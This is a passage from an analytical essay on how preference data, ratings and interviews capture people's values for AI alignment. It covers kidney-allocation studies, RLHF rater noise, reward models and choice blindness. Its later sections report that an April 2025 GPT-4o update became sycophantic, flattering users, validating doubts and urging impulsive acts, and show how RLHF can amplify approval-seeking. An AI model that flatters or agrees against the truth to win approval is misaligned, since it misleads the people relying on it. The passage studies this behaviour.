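Even when researchers let people refuse, they usually ask each question only once. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated questions across five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients described by eight facts. The results cover the 404 invited participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, only 132 of whom finished all five.

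Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients switching sides so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. In the two easiest pairs, one fact favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. For example, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B 10, but B had two dependants, no record of serious crime and a much longer wait, and the other four facts also favoured B. In the two middle pairs, two facts favoured each patient and four were equal, and in the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient.

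Response stability is the number of times a participant gave her most common answer to a pair, divided by the number of times she saw that pair. If Ana saw a pair ten times and chose A eight times, her stability would be 0.8. One sentence in the paper describes stability as the share of answers that deviate from the most common one, but the formula and its range of 0.5 to 1 fit only the share that match it.

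On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often on the harder pairs. A rate of 20 per cent is less consistent than it sounds. Someone who guessed on all ten occasions would usually pick one patient more often than the other by chance, so on average she would appear to depart from her usual answer only about 38 per cent of the time. That is less than twice the participants' rate on the least stable pairs. And if each of a participant's answers has an independent 80 per cent chance of being her usual one, any two of them will differ 32 per cent of the time.

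Keswani and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by how close the two patients' scores were under the participant's own fitted weights. For Ana, a choice between ten years of life and 6.3 years of waiting would have the maximum difficulty, because her weights score them equally. Choices were less stable when the pair was harder, when the participant drew on more of the facts, and when the participant took longer to respond. Stability was about 8 percentage points lower at the slow end of a participant's range of reaction times than at the fast end.

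Boerstler and colleagues, who had asked smaller groups similar questions in up to ten sessions, found the same pattern. In one disputed case, people took 9.1 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they didn't. This doesn't show that thinking makes people inconsistent, because a close call could both slow someone down and leave her answer open to small influences. But it is evidence against blaming the changes on haste alone.

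People might also change how they decide without changing their answers to six particular pairs. To test for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the agreement between two such models, corrected for chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would produce 50 per cent, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

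Model stability can be low even when a participant decides the same way every time, because 60 choices are too few to identify her way of deciding exactly. Boerstler and colleagues showed this with an imaginary participant who followed a fixed list of rules perfectly. Models fitted to her separate sessions agreed on only about 88 per cent of pairs, compared with about 80 per cent for real participants. More than half of the disagreement between real participants' models could therefore have come from the fitting.

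### Changes of mind and noise

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on both kinds of stability. They offer rival explanations of what happened in each group. The table also includes Boerstler and colleagues' explanation that a person may be indifferent between patients whose claims she finds nearly equal.

| Group | People | What the fitted models show | If the pattern reflects judgment | If it doesn't |
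|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Choices depend on few facts, and on fewer as sessions go on | They have settled on what matters most | They are tired and read less |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | The same narrowing, from a larger set of facts | They found their priorities by practising | They are tired and began with more to drop |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Many facts count in every session, with little change | They weigh everything, and some pairs are nearly equal for them | They have not yet formed a view |
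| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Many facts count, and their weights shift a lot | They take each case on its own terms or are still learning | They answer by mood or in a hurry |

The last group answered faster than the third, which somewhat supports the suggestion that its members were hurrying. Fatigue and settled judgment explain the first two groups' records about equally well, since either would lead people to use fewer facts.

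The groups also differed in how well a system could learn from their choices. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate Bradley-Terry model for each participant, using a small neural network to score the patients. The average error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. A GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices together had a smaller gap of 0.05, but it made more errors in every group.

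Some of the gap is unavoidable. If Ana departs from her usual answer at random one time in five, even a perfect record of her usual answers will mispredict her one time in five. The change in errors over time is more informative. For the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session became less accurate as participants moved further from that session. Constant random noise would have kept the error rate level, so something about these people's choices was changing, though they could have been getting more tired rather than revising their views.

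The repeated pairs could provide a sharper test because each appeared twice in a session. If Ana chose A both times on Monday and B both times on Friday, her view, or at least her mood, has probably changed. If she chose A once and B once on Monday, she probably had no settled view of that pair. A short session after a week's rest could also help show why a participant had stopped using most of the facts. If she had stopped reading them because she was tired, she should use more of them again, but if she had settled her priorities, she should not.

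### Which answer to keep

Suppose Ana chose A in her first two sessions and B in the last three. A system could keep the earliest answer, the latest, the most common or some average. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why she changed her answer, and that no record of choices, however long, shows the reason.

A constructivist has another reason to agree, since a judgment's date doesn't make it more authoritative. On Street's account, the answer to keep is the one that withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of Ana's other judgments. That is probably B if she came to see that long waits matter more than she had thought. It may well be A if she was skipping the line about life expectancy by the third session. If she thinks the two patients have equal claims, neither answer is her judgment, and she may have held the same view throughout while picking at random. The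 patients would still care who got the kidney, so a system that recorded her indifference would need a fair way to break the tie.

Keeping only the stable answers would be simpler, but it would not ensure that those answers were considered. Stability is one mark of a considered judgment, but a participant who always picked the patient with more years to gain, without reading anything else, would also give almost perfectly stable answers. Repeating the cases would show that she had a rule, but not whether she had ever thought about it.

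Stable choices may also fail to show everything that matters to a person. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each fact had influenced them, and compared the scores with the fitted weights. The mismatch was largest in the two groups with stable answers, probably because these people based their choices on a few facts but described more of them as important. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it didn't appear when participants ranked the facts or explained their strategy in writing. A mismatch also doesn't prove that anyone misjudged what mattered to her. Some of the interviewees wanted to use certain facts only as tie-breakers, and a tie-breaker can matter to someone while rarely deciding a case, so a system built only on the stable choices could miss it.

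People can also be inconsistent because their views change as they think. While explaining their reasoning, four of the twenty interviewees changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, but realized while comparing two patients that those hours might indicate quality of life. In data that records only choices, such a change would look the same as a careless mistake.

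Discarding unstable answers would remove much of the useful data. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, participants were at least 99 per cent stable on the easy pairs, but almost everyone gave the same answers to those, so they show little about how a particular person weighs one concern against another. That information comes from the hard pairs, where stability was between 86 and 88 per cent. Asking people to reconsider every answer would be expensive, but a designer could ask them to reconsider only the answers that changed, and let them reply "neither".

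## Quick ratings of AI answers

People who rate AI answers often have to give a score even when they have no view. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how rating works in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. A participant types a message, up to four language models answer it, and she scores each answer from 1 to 100. She usually does this in about six conversations, some about her values or a controversial topic. In other RLHF projects, raters see two answers and choose the better one.

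*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind RLHF: the rater has a preference about the answer, the task captures that preference, and combining the ratings of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Critics have mostly challenged the third, because people who disagree may hold different values. Ghafouri and colleagues instead ask whether the ratings express preferences at all, which a constructivist also needs to know.

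They accept that the assumptions hold fairly well when one answer is plainly better than another, but expect them to hold less well when people judge whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive. Those are also the ratings from which a system could learn the most about values.

### Answers without opinions

Long before chatbots, survey researchers and psychologists had reasons to doubt that people's answers always reflect attitudes they hold. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones, which suggested that many were non-attitudes, given more or less at random by people with no opinion. Jon Krosnick, whose later work Ghafouri and colleagues cite, argued that people give such answers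 to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "don't know" as an option changes the pattern of answers a great deal.

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, so choosing and pricing gave opposite rankings. Asking raters to score answers could therefore produce a different reward model from asking them to choose between answers, even if every rater pays attention.

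In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller proposed that people's answers vary because they hold many considerations about a political topic, some on each side, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose Ana has three favourable thoughts and two unfavourable ones about a chatbot's reply, and she rates it by the first that occurs to her. She will approve of it 60 per cent of the time, and two of her ratings will disagree 48 per cent of the time.

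A reward model can represent this as a mild preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it may be reasonable to train on it. But the 60 per cent depends on each thought being equally likely to come to mind. If the rating page asks whether the reply was friendly, Ana and everyone else who uses the page will think of its friendliness first.

### The greeting and the reactor

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. They call the table's "on-the-spot preference" a "constructed preference", a term from psychology. The examples come from PRISM, and in each, one person rated the same reply more than once. The last column shows how they classified 44 such cases.

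| Type | What produced the rating | Reply | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to give a score | A standard greeting in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 (57%) |
| On-the-spot preference | Whichever consideration was salient | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artefact | Inattention or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 | 4 (9%) |
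| Genuine preference | A real attitude, in this case an unsettled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 (2%) |

They recommend that engineers discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and fix the task that produces artefacts. Engineers should also ask for on-the-spot preferences more carefully and interpret them with caution. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training.

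Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people's ratings were inconsistent by finding pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

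Both percentages include differences that a careful rater might intend. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the prompts matched but the answers differed, so one answer may have been better. Ghafouri and colleagues also report 54.9 per cent for a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, but that pool probably includes the competing answers within each conversation, which raters are supposed to score differently.

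The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 106 cases, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which is correct by the rule in the paper's appendix, but the headline figure counts these cases as inconsistencies. The other three pairs of prompts are a cleaner test because they make equivalent requests in different words. On these, 29.2 per cent of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7 per cent by more than 30.

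In the most striking example, one rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to run a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The first was about ignoring alarms, and the second was about suppressing automatic shutdown while maximising power. A single researcher judged the two equivalent, but the raters as a group seem to have disagreed, since their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. Some of them may have taken the second request for ordinary engineering.

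A less dramatic pair, about finding weaknesses in software, is better evidence of instability. The two wordings had almost equal average scores, 48.2 and 49.3, so the group saw no difference in harm between them, but 22.2 per cent of the raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

### What the 44 repeats can show

The greeting's scores of 10, 50 and 100 could reflect a consistent comparison with different answers, because PRISM's participants score several answers side by side. A standard greeting might seem excellent beside a garbled reply and dull beside three warmer ones. Without that explanation, the scores look like a clear non-attitude, because it is hard to imagine a value that would produce all three. Checking would require seeing the other answers on the screen each time. The variation would matter less to a company that used only the order of the scores within each conversation.

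The 44 cases are also weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only repeats whose scores differed by 15 points or more. If there were 400 identical repeats in total, the 25 non-attitudes would make up about 6 per cent of them, but if there were only 60, they would make up 42 per cent. The selection would also miss anyone who has no view and always answers 50.

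Ghafouri and colleagues could not observe what the raters were thinking, so they classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or creative ones. They take this pattern as support for their four types, but much of it results from using content to classify the cases. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

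The 57 per cent is less of a problem for constructing values than it seems. A system that ignored every rating of "Hello" would lose almost nothing people care about. Inconsistent ratings of value-laden replies would matter more, but there were only four. Three of the four were on-the-spot preferences, which may still draw on things the rater cares about.

### Strict raters and consistent raters

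Ghafouri and colleagues next ask whether inconsistency changes the labels that a company would train on. For this they use a different measure, which compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts:

inconsistency = (variance of her scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of her scores)

The average was clearly below 1, so most people rated prompts on the same theme more alike than random prompts, which suggests that their ratings had some structure. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

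However, this measure doesn't test whether people would give the same answers again. Suppose one rater gives all five prompts about self-harm a score of 100. Her scores don't vary, so her inconsistency is 0. Another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because each is more dangerous than the last. If her scores for other prompts are equally spread out, her inconsistency will be about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Yet both raters might give the same scores a month later, and the second has drawn distinctions that the first ignored.

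Strictness could therefore produce some of the apparent consistency, because a person who rates nearly everything on a theme as very harmful has little room to vary. The results don't show that the consistent raters thought harder. If the lenient raters hold a lenient view, filtering them out replaces their values with other people's, much as filtering for confidence can remove dissenters.

Choosing raters from only one half of the group also changes some verdicts. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when the raters came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Small panels are unreliable even when chosen at random. If 45 per cent of a population would call a prompt harmful, a majority of a random panel of five will call it harmful about 41 per cent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues leave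 open whether filtering would improve the trained model.

A direct test would repeat the same items. They suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that a 5 per cent repeat would add 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar job. This would expose many random answers, but it wouldn't show whether people had thought about the answers they gave consistently. The repeated choices between kidney patients didn't show this either. The test would also miss differences in interpretation. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass.

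### Whether a better model of noise would be enough

Engineers can reply that they already have tools for unreliable raters. They can, for example, give each person a reliability k, so that the chance of her preferring answer *a* to answer *b* becomes 1/(1 + e^(−k(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is an answer's score. Someone who guesses has a k of 0, so her ratings have no effect on the scores. With more elaborate models that also allow for differences between items, engineers might find that ratings of greetings carry little information.

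Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but say the four types are still needed because each requires different treatment. Suppose Ana picks each of two answers half the time. The model can give the answers equal scores whether she has no opinion, is torn between honesty and kindness, or thinks the answers are equally good. But a designer constructing Ana's values should discard her ratings in the first case, ask her about honesty and kindness in the second, and record a tie in the third.

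*Position* also answers that the errors tend toward leniency, since inconsistent raters were more lenient, whereas in standard noise models errors cancel out. This answer is less convincing because it relies on the measure that may not separate consistency from strictness. *Position* does not establish that lenient scores are errors.

Influences that all the raters share are more worrying. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can push many raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree won't remove the bias. For instance, if a long shift made everyone favour short, soothing answers, the raters would agree and the model would treat them as reliable. Adding raters or estimating k better wouldn't help, but asking the same people again after a rest might.

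### What people say matters and what they reward

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants also rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. On average, they gave helpfulness 89.6 out of 100 and factual, informative answers 88.7, but answers that reflected their own values only 54.2. Chen and colleagues compared these stated priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models.

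Answer length had the strongest association with the scores, although no survey question was about length. Among answers to the same message, controlling for the model that wrote them, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with scores 2.14 points lower.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. They first measured qualities by features of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for how informative an answer was, and detected no difference by stated priority. When they instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, people who gave a quality higher priority did reward it more, by an average of 0.85 points for each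 standard deviation of priority.

The association disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as a priority for safety with a model's reputation for creativity. This suggests that it didn't arise simply because some models are better at everything. The ratings therefore seem to contain some information about what people say they care about. But the association is weak compared with the effect of length, and it comes from averages over many people's perceptions of 21 models whose reputations were very similar across qualities.

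People may use length partly as a clue to other qualities, since they perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. If so, someone who scores a long answer highly may value information rather than length. A reward model trained on her scores could still learn to favour length, and the language model could then get high scores with padding she doesn't value.

People's requests in their own words were more informative on this point. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores, and the result held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. Their rules for finding such requests missed about four in five of them, so the estimate is rough.

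An individual's values are much harder to learn from so few ratings. People differed in how much they rewarded length, but estimates of this difference from two halves of a person's conversations had a correlation of only about 0.02. A model fitted to everyone's scores correctly predicted which of two answers a person would prefer in 65.8 per cent of cases. Adding the most useful kind of personal information raised this accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11. A company that wants accurate predictions therefore has little reason to find out how Ana differs from other raters.

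### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter people or agree with them when they needed an honest answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

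OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores a plain reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering reply 2 points above the plain one. If the thumbs data have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the plain reply leads by (1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w. Once w exceeds one-third, training favours the flattering reply, even though the main signal still scores the plain one higher.

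The tests before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of users' positive signals. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

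The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

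OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode is therefore good evidence that users' approval can fail to reveal a serious fault, but weaker evidence that training on the thumbs data caused it.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

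*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a small bias among raters into a large change in behaviour. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it 20 per cent of the time. If 55 per cent of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, the reward model scores agreement higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With a β of 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^2, or about 7.4. The model then agrees with the false belief about 65 per cent of the time, although only 55 per cent of raters preferred agreement.

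Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a bias. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common. On the others it made agreement rarer, so optimising for approval doesn't always produce flattery.

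Agreement is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was in three sets of human preferences, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In many cases the preference for agreement was strongest when the user was right.

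The sets differed most when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, favoured agreement by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the first group may choose what they like, while the second may think more about values. If so, a designer could get closer to evaluative judgments by changing the question and the people who answer it. But the three sets also contain different conversations, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

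### What approval records

Approval doesn't simply rise with flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with an AI and another 198 used one to improve their emails. Each person used one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy first was the most reliable in separate tests. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers, it was right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version. But people found it less respectful and less satisfying.

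But two versions told to be agreeable were rated no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because it was already quite agreeable. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. The satisfaction scores seem to have reflected how the conversation felt. A system that treated them as ratings of the help's quality would have penalised the most accurate version without improving the emails.

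When researchers ask people why they prefer an agreeable AI, they sometimes give reasons other than the usefulness of its advice. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would like to continue with. 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

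These choices don't look like non-attitudes. People can value being understood, and most of the accounts of valuing would allow a constructivist to include that in the construction. But recording the choice as a judgment that the advice was good would be a mistake. Ana's thumbs-up for the flattering reply could have the same explanation, and asking her separately whether the reply was accurate would help show whether it does.

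Some people later regret what they approved of at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and a separate set in which users had left feedback, looking for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to the AI. Severe cases were rare, but conversations with at least a moderate risk received more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may really want to defer to an AI.

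In about 50 cases, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the message was sent can't reflect regret that came later, so a designer who wants to know whether the advice fitted someone's values would have to ask again afterwards.

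## Stated reasons and written text

Ana's thumbs-up doesn't show why she liked the flattering reply. If she had written "it cheered me up after a bad day", a system could have worked out that the same reply might annoy her in the morning, and that she wasn't vouching for its accuracy. Written text can include the reason for a preference, which a click, a choice or a rating leaves out. It also has the content that a constructivist's procedure needs, and it is the obvious place to look for the judgment that most accounts of valuing include. Text therefore seems the best substitute for evaluative attitudes, provided that people know their reasons and mean what they write.

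### What a preference leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers treat preferences as basic when people derive them from values and reasons. In the theory of rational choice, a preference is just an ordering of two options. It omits the reason for the ordering, so a system with only preferences can't tell how the person would want it to treat an option she has never seen. Ana may prefer her newspaper to the clips because it is accurate or because it is calm, and whether she would want a calm but careless podcast depends on which reason she has.

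Many of the reasons people give use thick evaluative concepts, such as honesty, health or humour, which both describe a thing and evaluate it, unlike a thin concept such as "better". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is too simple to treat each thick concept as a feature, give it a weight, and add up the results, partly because applying such a concept can take a good deal of reasoning. For instance, to judge whether an act was helpful, someone has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the act brought it closer.

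They propose a three-stage model of decisions. A person evaluates the options separately under each concept, then tries to weigh the evaluations against one another, and then decides. In their example, someone can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Staying is better in terms of freedom, but moving is better in terms of security. The second stage may produce a ranking, perhaps with a justification, or it may produce no ranking.

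A utility function can't represent the last outcome, because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If staying and moving had equal utility, a $100 bonus for moving would make the person prefer to move. But many people in this position would be no closer to a decision, because they neither rank one option above the other nor think the two are equally good. A record of their choice wouldn't show this, but they could easily say it.

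This account suits a constructivist because evaluations under concepts such as freedom look much like the judgments about reasons that Street starts from. Some psychologists deny that reasons usually cause people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, answering that reasons can still justify a choice they didn't cause. If so, someone asked why she made a choice may defend it well without explaining how it came about.

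### Interviews about values

People tend to offer slogans or single words when asked directly for their values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get more specific answers. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for one that is intimate and open at the time. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it concerns something she wants to honour in the friendship.

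Five hundred people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, took part. Each picked one of three hypothetical questions to ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one from someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A GPT-4 chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, then asked about choices the participant had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

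The chatbot wrote up the result as a "values card", which has a title, a one-sentence instruction and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity" instructs ChatGPT to spark genuine curiosity in the user and help her do the same for others. Its list includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide her towards her passions. The card is far more usable than the word "curiosity". In the same format, "honesty" becomes several values, such as admitting the limits of the evidence and speaking from the heart when it feels risky.

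Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt that the process had represented them well. That is a good result for a 15-minute interview, but it only measures satisfaction. It doesn't show that the cards describe what guides people's choices, because nobody compared the cards with later choices. It also doesn't show that participants would have rejected an inaccurate card.

Some cards also described more than one participant. When a new card closely resembled an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card, so the 500 interviews yielded only 85 distinct values. In a later check, 95 per cent of participants said that the merged value represented them well. They may have shared the value, or they may have agreed too readily.

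### Reflective dialogue and spoken explanations

A better test of an interview is whether it helps a system predict the person's judgments. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people to judge whether a computer-controlled farmer behaved respectfully. The farmer moved around a small grid, picking apples near three others, each with an orchard. Another nine people judged Moral Machine accidents.

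Participants first commented on a few examples. A language model (GPT-3.5) then guessed which features they relied on, suggested others they might consider, and asked whether each mattered. Next, it looked for the example where it was least certain of the participant's verdict. Its uncertainty was 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it assigned to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1, so it would ask about the example with the first pair. Finally, the model used the whole conversation to predict the participant's verdicts on new scenarios.

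On respect, it scored 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a version that used comments on examples but no reflective dialogue. The score averages accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing gets 50 per cent. On the accidents, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent, but with nine people the size of that gain is very uncertain.

A second comparison uses small neural networks trained on 30 verdicts, without any words. On respect, a network trained on one person's verdicts averaged 59 per cent, and one trained on everybody's together did no better than guessing. The participants meant different things by "respect". One cared only whether the farmer stayed in his own quarter of the grid, while three others used seven criteria each. On the accidents, where people agreed more, the individual networks reached 79 per cent and easily beat the dialogue, which used six examples. Words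 seem most useful when people disagree and examples are scarce.

Participants gave the test verdicts after the dialogue, and several said that the model's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect involved. Some of the nine-point gain could therefore have come from people moving towards the model's criteria, rather than from the model learning theirs. Collecting verdicts before the dialogue as well would have separated the two effects.

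He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, avoided this problem by asking for explanations only after each person had finished judging. They had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of AI answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. The annotators then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their thinking aloud. A language model was given one to eight of a person's past judgments and predicted that person's other judgments. The table shows the model's average accuracy when it was given different kinds of information about the person.

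| What the model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Past judgments only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and a log of clicks and viewing times | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgments, log and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The spoken reasons improved accuracy a little and the logs lowered it, which fits the argument for using people's words over their behaviour. In the best combination of model and examples, spoken reasons raised accuracy on harmlessness to 58.1 per cent, 9.9 points higher than the same model achieved with no information about the person.

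These gains are modest. The system didn't reliably beat always guessing a person's most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the consensus, the system predicted her answer correctly in about 36 per cent of cases, not much above the third that random guessing would get. He and colleagues do report other signs that it was following individuals. Collecting the reasons also took about five times as long per item as logging the clicks.

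He and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation given after the fact may partly rationalise the decision. Better predictions don't rule this out. If Ana always cites accuracy to justify her choices, her justifications may help predict her next choice even if she is really swayed by an answer's confident tone.

### Arguing for the opposite view

People's accounts of what matters to them often match their behaviour only loosely, as with the stated priorities in PRISM and the self-reported weights in the kidney studies. People have also explained choices they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the reason, and people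 explained why they had picked the face they had in fact turned down. Failure to notice the swap is called choice blindness.

A choice between strangers' faces matters little, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the trick on moral attitudes in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with twelve moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

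Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed the opposite statements underneath. A participant who had strongly agreed that the state ought to forbid such surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed that the state ought to permit it. The experimenter then asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed.

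Participants corrected only 47 per cent of the reversed answers, even counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations. They unanimously judged 53 per cent of participants to have argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

Participants were less likely to miss a reversal when their opinion was strong, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals when they had marked 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general did no better than others. Politically active people were more likely to notice a reversal if it concerned a current controversy than if it concerned a general principle.

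Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that these people had no real attitudes, because it would mean that half the population has no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The rating scale doesn't explain the result well either, since people defended the new position in their own words and with about the right strength.

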